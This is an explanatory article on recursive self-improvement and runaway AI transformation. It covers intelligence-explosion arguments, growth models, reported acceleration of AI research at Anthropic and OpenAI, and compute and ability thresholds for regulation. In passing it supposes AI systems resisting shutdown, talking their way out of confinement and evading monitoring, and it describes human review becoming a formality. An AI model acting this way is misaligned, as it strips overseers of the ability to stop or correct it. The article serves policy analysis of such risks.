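# Safeguards against a runaway transformation by AI, and who decides whether humanity undergoes a singularity

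## What a runaway transformation by AI would be

A runaway transformation by AI is a change in human society that comes from AI systems building better AI systems, happens too fast for people to make decisions about it, and leaves nobody able to stop or undo it. This has not happened. Mathematicians were discussing the possibility in the 1950s, but for decades afterwards it interested science-fiction writers and others outside universities more than it interested academics. It is now a practical matter because the companies that make the most capable AI systems use them to do much of the work of building the next ones.

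### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers through a training run rather than by hand. During the run, thousands of specialised chips process large amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the numbers. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. All this takes a lot of compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run AI, which engineers count in operations. Full-size runs are expensive, so researchers first test ideas on smaller models.

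*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work of building AI into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up machines and overseeing training. Research means choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

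In research, Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Claude agents have also run an open-ended project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

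People are still better than AI at choosing the problem. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and had another Claude model judge whether the researcher's or the model's next step was better. The best model of April 2026 won 64% of the time. That sample favours the models, since the person had chosen badly in every case. On 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

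These are a company's figures about its own product. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, pointed out that they appeared days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics read such announcements as business strategy. Still, Anthropic's rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes much the same division of labour. It reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour, while people still set the priorities and judged the results. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, people there also decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, which is the most important of these powers for preventing a runaway process.

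### Good's argument of 1965

The fear that machines might improve themselves out of human reach is about as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, traces it to a 1951 text in which the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to overtake people quickly and at some stage to take control. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the war, described a mechanism for this in 1959 and gave it its lasting form in 1965. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the argument, spelled out a step that Good had left implicit, the fourth of these:

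1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed this machine. Since it can design something better than the best that people can design, it can design something better than itself.
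5. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to the one after that.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process in the last two steps is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce better AI systems, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. It ends in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

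The weak point is the fifth step. Good's premises compare the first machine with people, but they don't specify how large each later gain will be or how long it will take. Suppose the first successor is 10% more capable than its designer, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but capability levels off about 21% above its starting point. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink like this and intervals between them that do not lengthen. Chalmers therefore treats the leap from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman AI as a premise that needs its own defence. He also notes that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems.

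Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. This qualification matters for policy because a safeguard against an intelligence explosion is a deliberate attempt to create a defeater.

Good (1965) wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine. He thought that if engineers could make a machine with ordinary human ability, they could probably make an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost. People would never have to invent anything after it, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observed that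 people who quote Good often drop this condition. Barrat also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good, then in his eighties, suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over.

### Vinge's singularity

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) brought the word "singularity" into wide use. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote the essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He credits an earlier use to the mathematician John von Neumann, who said that accelerating technology was approaching a singularity in human history. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge meant the arrival of intelligence greater than human. Vinge saw four ways this could happen: superhumanly intelligent computers,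 large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He argued that once such minds drive progress, they will create still more intelligent minds even faster, and existing ways of predicting the world will stop working. To humans, this would be an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

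Vinge did not think that anyone could prevent a singularity. He wrote that each advance in automation brings such a great economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He thought confinement would fail too, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually talk its way out. A mind with strict built-in rules would lose out to less restricted competitors. These are claims about competition in general, and whether they hold for a technology that depends on a few very large data centres is an empirical question. But Vinge also wrote that people have some freedom to set the initial conditions, because they start the process.

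Other writers use the word differently. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense (rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences), a core sense (Good's intelligence explosion) and a strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. The strict sense comes from mathematics, where growth has a singularity if it becomes infinite in a finite time. The standard illustration supposes that computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and that the designers are AI systems running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the total time is

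2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers says, though the limits may lie far above human level.

For decisions about the future, the sense of "singularity" that matters is closest to Vinge's, a transformation of civilisation by greater-than-human intelligence, beyond which people cannot foresee or steer events. An intelligence explosion could cause a singularity, but not necessarily at once. Anthropic expects that even if AI development became fully automated, most people would still feel change at the pace of things that intelligence cannot speed up, such as the growth of a friendship or the discovery of a drug's long-term effects.

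### Three degrees of automation

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. The usual picture of one program rewriting its own code is misleading. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a research arrangement that may include AI agents, automated tests, data centres and people. If people can be part of the loop, much depends on what they do in it, and public discussion often treats three different situations as one.

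In the mildest case, AI helps researchers, who decide what to study and hand over tasks. OpenAI's "automated research intern" is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) reports that the company said it had achieved this by September. Such help can already speed up AI development considerably.

At the next stage, AI does the research and people approve it. The systems propose experiments, run them and write up the findings, while people set the overall direction, accept or reject results and decide whether to train a successor. Anthropic thinks the industry is probably heading toward this stage. By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" that would set its own research questions with less supervision. Whether that would still count as research with human approval depends on what OpenAI's staff continue to approve.

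The third situation is a loop in which AI systems generate, evaluate and carry out one improvement after another with little human direction, though they still depend on chips and electricity that people supply. In Anthropic's description, the pace of progress would then depend on available compute and on gains in efficiency, and people would mostly try to verify what the systems had done.

Evidence for the mildest degree does not establish the strongest. Wen's September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, concluded that systems can retain useful changes they make to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at making such changes, but that studies had not yet demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates. A separate 2026 survey with the same main title covers 1,250 papers and finds that much of the work described as "self-evolving" or in similar terms is bounded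 refinement, which settles after a few rounds.

The line between approval and no approval is hard to hold, because human approval can come to mean less and less without anyone deciding to remove people from the process. Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and a Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are added to the code. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a related point with a mathematical model, in which a development process can be almost closed even with many people taking part, if AI contributions pass through them efficiently. A better test than counting people is whether a reviewer could refuse a step for reasons they understand, and whether the loop would then stop.

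### What makes a transformation runaway

The most obvious mark of a runaway transformation is its speed relative to people's ability to respond. Anthropic remarks that no amount of machine intelligence can make elections happen sooner than a constitution dictates. The relevant comparison is between the generation time, which is how long the loop takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor, and the time people need to notice a problem, argue about it and act. If a generation takes three months and a legislature takes two years to pass a law, eight generations go by before the law passes.

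Another mark of a runaway transformation is that nobody can stop it. This could happen because AI systems resist being switched off, or because each company can halt its own work but not the others'. In Anthropic's view, a pause by one laboratory would mainly change which laboratory is ahead.

The last mark of a runaway transformation is that it cannot be undone. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, describes a "point of no return" after which humanity could not regain control of AI systems. Whether a process can be undone is separate from whether it can be stopped. A bank run can be impossible to stop, but the economy may still recover afterwards. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can stop publishing new ones, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

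A transformation is runaway when it has all three marks, and some awkward cases show why each is there.

A fast transformation is not a runaway one if people control it. For example, a company's AI systems might produce a better model every month, and medicine and industry might change very quickly, but each model stays in a closed data centre until staff have tested it, and the staff can refuse to continue. This could become a runaway transformation if a month were no longer long enough for the tests to reveal anything. Even before then, only the company's staff are in control, which does little to reassure everyone else.

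A slow change that ends in a state nobody can reverse is better described as lock-in than as a runaway transformation. For example, over sixty years governments, firms and families might hand one task after another to AI. Each handover would be sensible, but in the end no one would remember how to run a power grid or a court without it. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks a gradual increase in AI capabilities is more likely than a sudden runaway. That could give people a chance to intervene, but they might not take it, and the result could be as bad as that of a fast change. Speed still belongs in the definition of a runaway transformation. Without it, the adoption of farming would count as one too, and the term would no longer single out the special difficulty that events move faster than people can make decisions. Because lock-in can happen slowly,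 a speed limit would do little to prevent it.

A fast change can be runaway even if most people welcome it. Suppose an intelligence explosion cures most diseases and ends poverty within a few years, both of which Chalmers counts among its possible benefits, and that nobody could have halted it or can now reverse it. It is still runaway, because the definition concerns control, not whether the outcome is good. People who are delighted in the third year may change their minds in the tenth, but by then their opinion would have no effect. Their delight also doesn't show that they gave informed and free agreement beforehand.

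### Two separate questions

OpenAI says it will advocate international approaches to preserving human control and to determining when and how AI development should slow or stop. Anthropic writes that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Proposals like these combine two questions. The first is which warning signs, limits, inspections or bans could stop or slow a runaway process, and against whom they would work. The second is who, if anyone, is entitled to let such a process go ahead on behalf of everybody it would affect. A company with a perfectly reliable off-switch for its own models would still not have settled who is entitled to make that decision. A world assembly could vote against a singularity but be unable to enforce the vote because it had no way to find out what was running in a data centre.

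## How fast self-improvement could go, and how much time it would leave to decide

How much time people entitled to decide about a runaway process will have depends on how quickly each generation of AI systems can produce a better one, and on whether that pace keeps rising.

### Three kinds of growth

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out which conditions would produce which kind of growth. Let A be some measure of an AI system's capability and dA/dt the rate at which it rises. If the rate is proportional to the level already reached, then

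dA/dt = kA, which gives A(t) = A₀e^(kt),

where A₀ is the starting level and k is a constant. This is exponential growth. Capability doubles again and again, and every doubling takes the same time, as with money at a fixed rate of compound interest.

Economists allow for stronger or weaker feedback by raising A to a power p:

dA/dt = kA^p.

If p is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. If p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. With p = 2, for example, the solution is

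A(t) = 1 / (k(t* − t)), where t* = 1/(kA₀).

As the date t* approaches, the denominator falls to zero and A grows past every finite level, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach that point. The claim is only that such a curve might fit well for a while, before growth hits some limit.

Growth can also outrun every exponential and still be finite at every date. For example, the equation dA/dt = A log A has the solution A(t) = A₀^(e^t), whose exponent itself grows exponentially. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each of them became slightly more productive as their number grew, because they share ideas. To find out whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time, one adds up the time needed for each small gain in capability. If f(A) is the growth rate at level A, the total time from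 A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ upwards, and there is a singularity only if that total is finite.

### Why the generation time matters most

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI development goes in steps. A developer trains a model, puts it to work on research and then trains the next one. Ord therefore gives each turn of the loop its own generation time, T₁ for the first, T₂ for the second and so on, and proves that capability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if two things are true:

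- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- capability grows without limit as the generations go by.

Each generation adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can only become infinite by a given date if infinitely many generations occur before then. That requires the time per generation to fall towards zero quickly enough.

Even enormous gains per generation cannot produce a singularity if the time per generation falls too slowly. Suppose the generations take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on. The total time grows without limit, so capability is still finite at any given date, even if every generation multiplies it by a huge factor. If the times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, the total is finite, and there is a singularity even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability.

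Suppose each generation doubles capability and the first takes 12 months. Ten generations then multiply capability by 1,024. The table shows how long they take and how much of that time is left for a decision after the second generation, when capability is four times its starting level.

| Generation time | Time for ten generations | Time left after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Always 12 months | 120 months | 96 months |
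| Halves each time | about 24 months | about 6 months |
| Halves, but never falls below one month | 28.5 months | 10.5 months |

If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the tenth takes about 17 hours, the twentieth takes a minute, and infinitely many would fit into 24 months. If no generation can take less than a month, the first four take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the rest take a month each. Growth is then only exponential from the fifth generation onwards, but capability still doubles every month, a 4,096-fold increase in a year. The one-month minimum prevents a mathematical singularity but adds only four and a half months to the first ten generations.

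Ord thinks generation time very likely has a floor. Some improvement loops take decades, such as inventing new chipmaking machinery. Others take months, such as finding a better way to train models, or seconds, such as rewriting the software around a model. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system and would probably stop producing gains. He considers it plausible that an explosion would begin with exponential growth at the speed of human research, then accelerate while AI shortened the generation time. In that scenario, growth would become a much faster exponential once the generation time reached its floor, and would finally level off. A law could also impose a floor, for example by requiring a waiting period before a new model may work on its successor.

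People living through such a process would find it hard to tell whether it was heading for a singularity. Growth of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months might look like the start of one, but if the pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out, because growth can speed up or slow down later. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier companies to report their generation times. He also warns that the absence of a singularity would not be a reason to relax. If AI made research a steady ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at human speed.

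### How fast Anthropic is moving

The most direct outside evidence on the current pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

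The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

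Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AP (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, but omitted that the estimate is for well-specified tasks and may not carry over to work where nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like.

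Much of the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. But outsiders have to take a large part of the assessment on trust, and Anthropic's reason will apply to future assessments too, since facts that would help the public judge the pace of research may also help competitors speed up their own.

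Even an estimate near the middle of the range can be presented in different ways. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for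 AI-accelerated progress.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

The companies also publish figures that sound more dramatic than a doubling. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would without AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a later disclosure about how much of Anthropic's research and development AI was doing while people supervised it only at a high level. The share was 1% in March 2026 and 26% by August.

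None of these numbers measures the speed of research. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, and the parts that AI doesn't speed up limit the total gain, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes a researcher 40 hours, half of it spent writing code. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, those 20 hours shrink to 2.5 and the project takes 22.5 hours, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so the researcher could be at most twice as fast.

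The extra code may also be worth less. Anthropic's staff use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as long-postponed clean-up work. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't bring the next model four years closer. Each extra line also has to be reviewed, and code review is a bottleneck at the company. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

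The figure still deserves some weight. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to it and concluded that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive (Kwa, 2026). He says that others at METR disagree and that only Claude has checked his mathematics.

The staff poll is weaker evidence because people judge their own speed badly. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of an earlier staff survey, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

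OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday measures input. Agents could spend many of those days on experiments that fail, or on work that people later redo. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. METR's doubling is much smaller than these numbers, but it is more informative because it measures how much better the models became.

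### The case for an explosion

So far, AI has roughly doubled the pace at one company. The case for a much greater speedup rests on what would happen after AI had taken over all of the research. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI could take over the research within a few years, though they are not certain it will. They consider an acceleration that would compress years of progress into months or less. They focus on software because companies can use better software almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years.

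The argument begins with how much research AI could do. OpenAI's computers can generate around 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person up to eight hours. At that rate, the computers could do 20 million researcher-days of work per day. This estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, but even two million is far more than the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ. These AI researchers would make AI more efficient, and the same computers could then run more of them.

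Diminishing returns work against this, because good ideas become harder to find and additional researchers duplicate each other's work. Economists summarise the balance in a number r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, but slows down if r is below 1, even when AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues use estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, based on the history of three subfields of AI research.

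With the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes about 4.5 months at the current rate of progress, so nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so what is now a year of progress would take about five weeks.

This calculation assumes that r stays high and nothing else gets in the way, and both assumptions are doubtful. For two of the three subfields, the range of plausible values for r extends below 1, where there is no explosion. The estimates also come from years in which compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, so r could be higher.

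The time needed to train each new model is another difficulty. If the doublings in the calculation above continued, they would lead to a singularity, with software quality becoming infinite less than two months after the ninth doubling. The ninth doubling would take about two weeks, but a training run can take three months or more. To keep up, developers would have to get several doublings from a single run or find ways to improve a model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention the second possibility and say that nobody knows how far it can go.

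The evidence on compute is also mixed. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone cannot produce an explosion. But if small experiments reliably predict what will work at full size, this obstacle largely disappears. Data is another constraint, because text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers, but in biology checking an answer may require a slow experiment.

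An explosion is therefore a serious possibility, but far from certain. Chan and colleagues say that gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start one, although newer systems are probably getting close.

### Delays that intelligence cannot remove

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026), of Pfizer and the University of Tartu, argues against the idea of a sudden AI takeover, mainly because even a perfect researcher has to wait for experiments to finish. He simulated agents that make discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses, but each test takes the same time for every agent.

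Let b be the chance that an agent identifies the most productive hypothesis, and let q be the share of all available hypotheses that would help. If the agent fails to identify the best one, it picks at random. The chance that its next test is productive is

b + (1 − b)q.

If one hypothesis in ten is useful, a brilliant agent with b = 0.9 has a 0.91 chance of finding a useful one and an ordinary agent with b = 0.1 has a 0.19 chance, so the brilliant agent is just under five times as fast. Its advantage grows as useful hypotheses become rarer, but never exceeds 0.9 / 0.1, or ninefold. In the simulations, the brilliant agent finished 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary one.

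The length of each test made more difference to the total time. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, as it might on a computer, and 902 units when each test took 100, as it might in a laboratory. Luuk concludes that major breakthroughs in the physical world would still take months to years. His example is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012.

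The ninefold limit follows from the way the simulation defines intelligence. The simulated agents cannot design quicker tests, run thousands at once or learn more from each result, as a real superintelligence might. The more robust point is that some processes, such as the effect of a drug over several years, cannot be sped up.

Luuk also concedes that trial and error in purely digital domains can be very fast. AI research is mostly digital, and its closest equivalent to a slow laboratory experiment is a long training run, so his argument does little to show that self-improvement itself would be slow. It is a better reason to expect a delay between the arrival of superintelligence and its effects on medicine, manufacturing or energy.

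### What AI researchers expect

People who build AI disagree about which of these pictures is right, and their views differ partly by employer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with the 25 researchers who accepted, out of 182 invited. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

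Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to this through steady improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance.

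The company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism after decades of broken promises about AI, and some participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Both groups have reasons for their views, as well as incentives that could mislead them. The sample was small and not random, so it can't show what AI researchers in general believe. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

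Of the 20 people who took a clear position on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep them internal, self-improvement could be well under way before the public or a legislature knows there is anything to decide.

### How long a legislature, a treaty or a vote would have

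If AI research stays at about twice its old pace, a law that takes two years to pass will take effect after four years' worth of progress at the old pace. Parts of it will be out of date, but the legislature can amend it, and voters can replace the legislature. A treaty is harder. Anthropic points out that the inspection systems and trust behind earlier arms-control agreements took decades to develop. If developing them for AI took twenty years, the field would have made forty years' worth of progress at the old pace by then. Governments would still have time to reach a first agreement and correct its mistakes.

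The calculation by Chan and colleagues leaves much less time to decide. If work on a law began on the day AI took over all AI research, the pace of progress would pass ten times today's after 17 months, and the law would arrive seven months after that. In those seven months, AI research would make almost six years of progress at today's pace. A country could organise a referendum within 17 months, but only if it noticed the start promptly and already had an agreed question and a voting procedure. Countries could not set up a treaty with inspections from scratch in that time. Only rules already in force would apply, which is why Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

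The worked example shows how much the starting date matters. In the version with a one-month floor, if the legislature begins a law that takes two years to prepare at the start of the first generation, the law is ready when capability has grown 32-fold. If the legislature waits twelve months, until the first doubling is complete, the law is ready when capability has grown 131,072-fold. Yet the first doubling is the mildest part of the process, and a reasonable politician could easily see no emergency in it.

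If Luuk is right about experiments, institutions would have years to regulate new drugs, factories and machines, even after a very fast intelligence explosion. That time would be valuable, but it would come too late for deciding whether to build superintelligence, and it would not protect against harm that AI systems can do entirely through computers.

The academics who expect major obstacles may also be right, and there could then be decades to negotiate treaties and hold several rounds of elections. But someone could find a missing idea in any year, so governments cannot safely plan on having that time. They would also need to learn of the change soon after it happened. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. If each generation of AI took one month, two more generations would pass before an assessment of that length was finished.

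## Thresholds that would trigger a decision

Rules prepared in advance must specify when they take effect. They usually use a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability that triggers a new duty, check or decision. Rules can also depend on the compute that goes into a model, how fast models improve, or how much of the research people still do themselves.

### Training compute

A compute trigger depends on how many operations go into training a single model, by the developer's own count. Lawmakers like this trigger because a company has to plan a large training run and knows roughly how much compute it will take, so a rule can apply before the model exists. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency at frontier AI companies, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk.

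In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that the higher figure, 10^26 operations, misses many models. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's training record back to its earliest models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule relying on 10^26 alone can miss strong models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. Anthropic supported 10^26 in SB 53 as a starting point. Since June it has recommended 10^25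 for large developers, although it expects this to cover more of its own models than of its competitors'.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have passed the 10^26 threshold. If so, the trigger works for the strongest models but misses slightly weaker ones.

A lower figure helps only for a while. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. Lowering the trigger tenfold therefore buys

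log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years,

or about fifteen months. If AI doubled the pace of these efficiency gains, it would buy less than eight months.

The same trigger can fire too early if a developer with wasteful methods reaches the threshold with a mediocre model. It may also never fire, because it counts one model at a time. A company could improve its AI through thousands of small experiments and continuously running agents without any single training run reaching the threshold. This activity is growing quickly. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes instead counting all the compute a company spends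 on making AI more capable. This would include some harmless work, but the paper prefers that to leaving out work that speeds up AI, since companies would have a reason to relabel their projects to avoid being counted.

### Measured ability

An ability trigger depends on what a model can do, which is closer to what people worry about. Company staff test the model and compare the results with a stated level. Outsiders sometimes take part, but they depend heavily on the company. When METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

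Another measure, pretraining loss, takes fewer resources and is available earlier. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's losses and proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

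Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The biggest is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, 0.876 against 0.902, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit set between those losses would have caught GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable o3. The second problem is that companies could shift the number by changing how they train or how they format the test. The third is that a limit could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and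 how much AI speeds up AI research.

A test of ability comes too late if it applies only when a company releases a model. Kaplan's charts include three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above the company's best public model. For recursive self-improvement, what matters is when staff begin using a model to help develop the next one, which can be months before any customer sees it.

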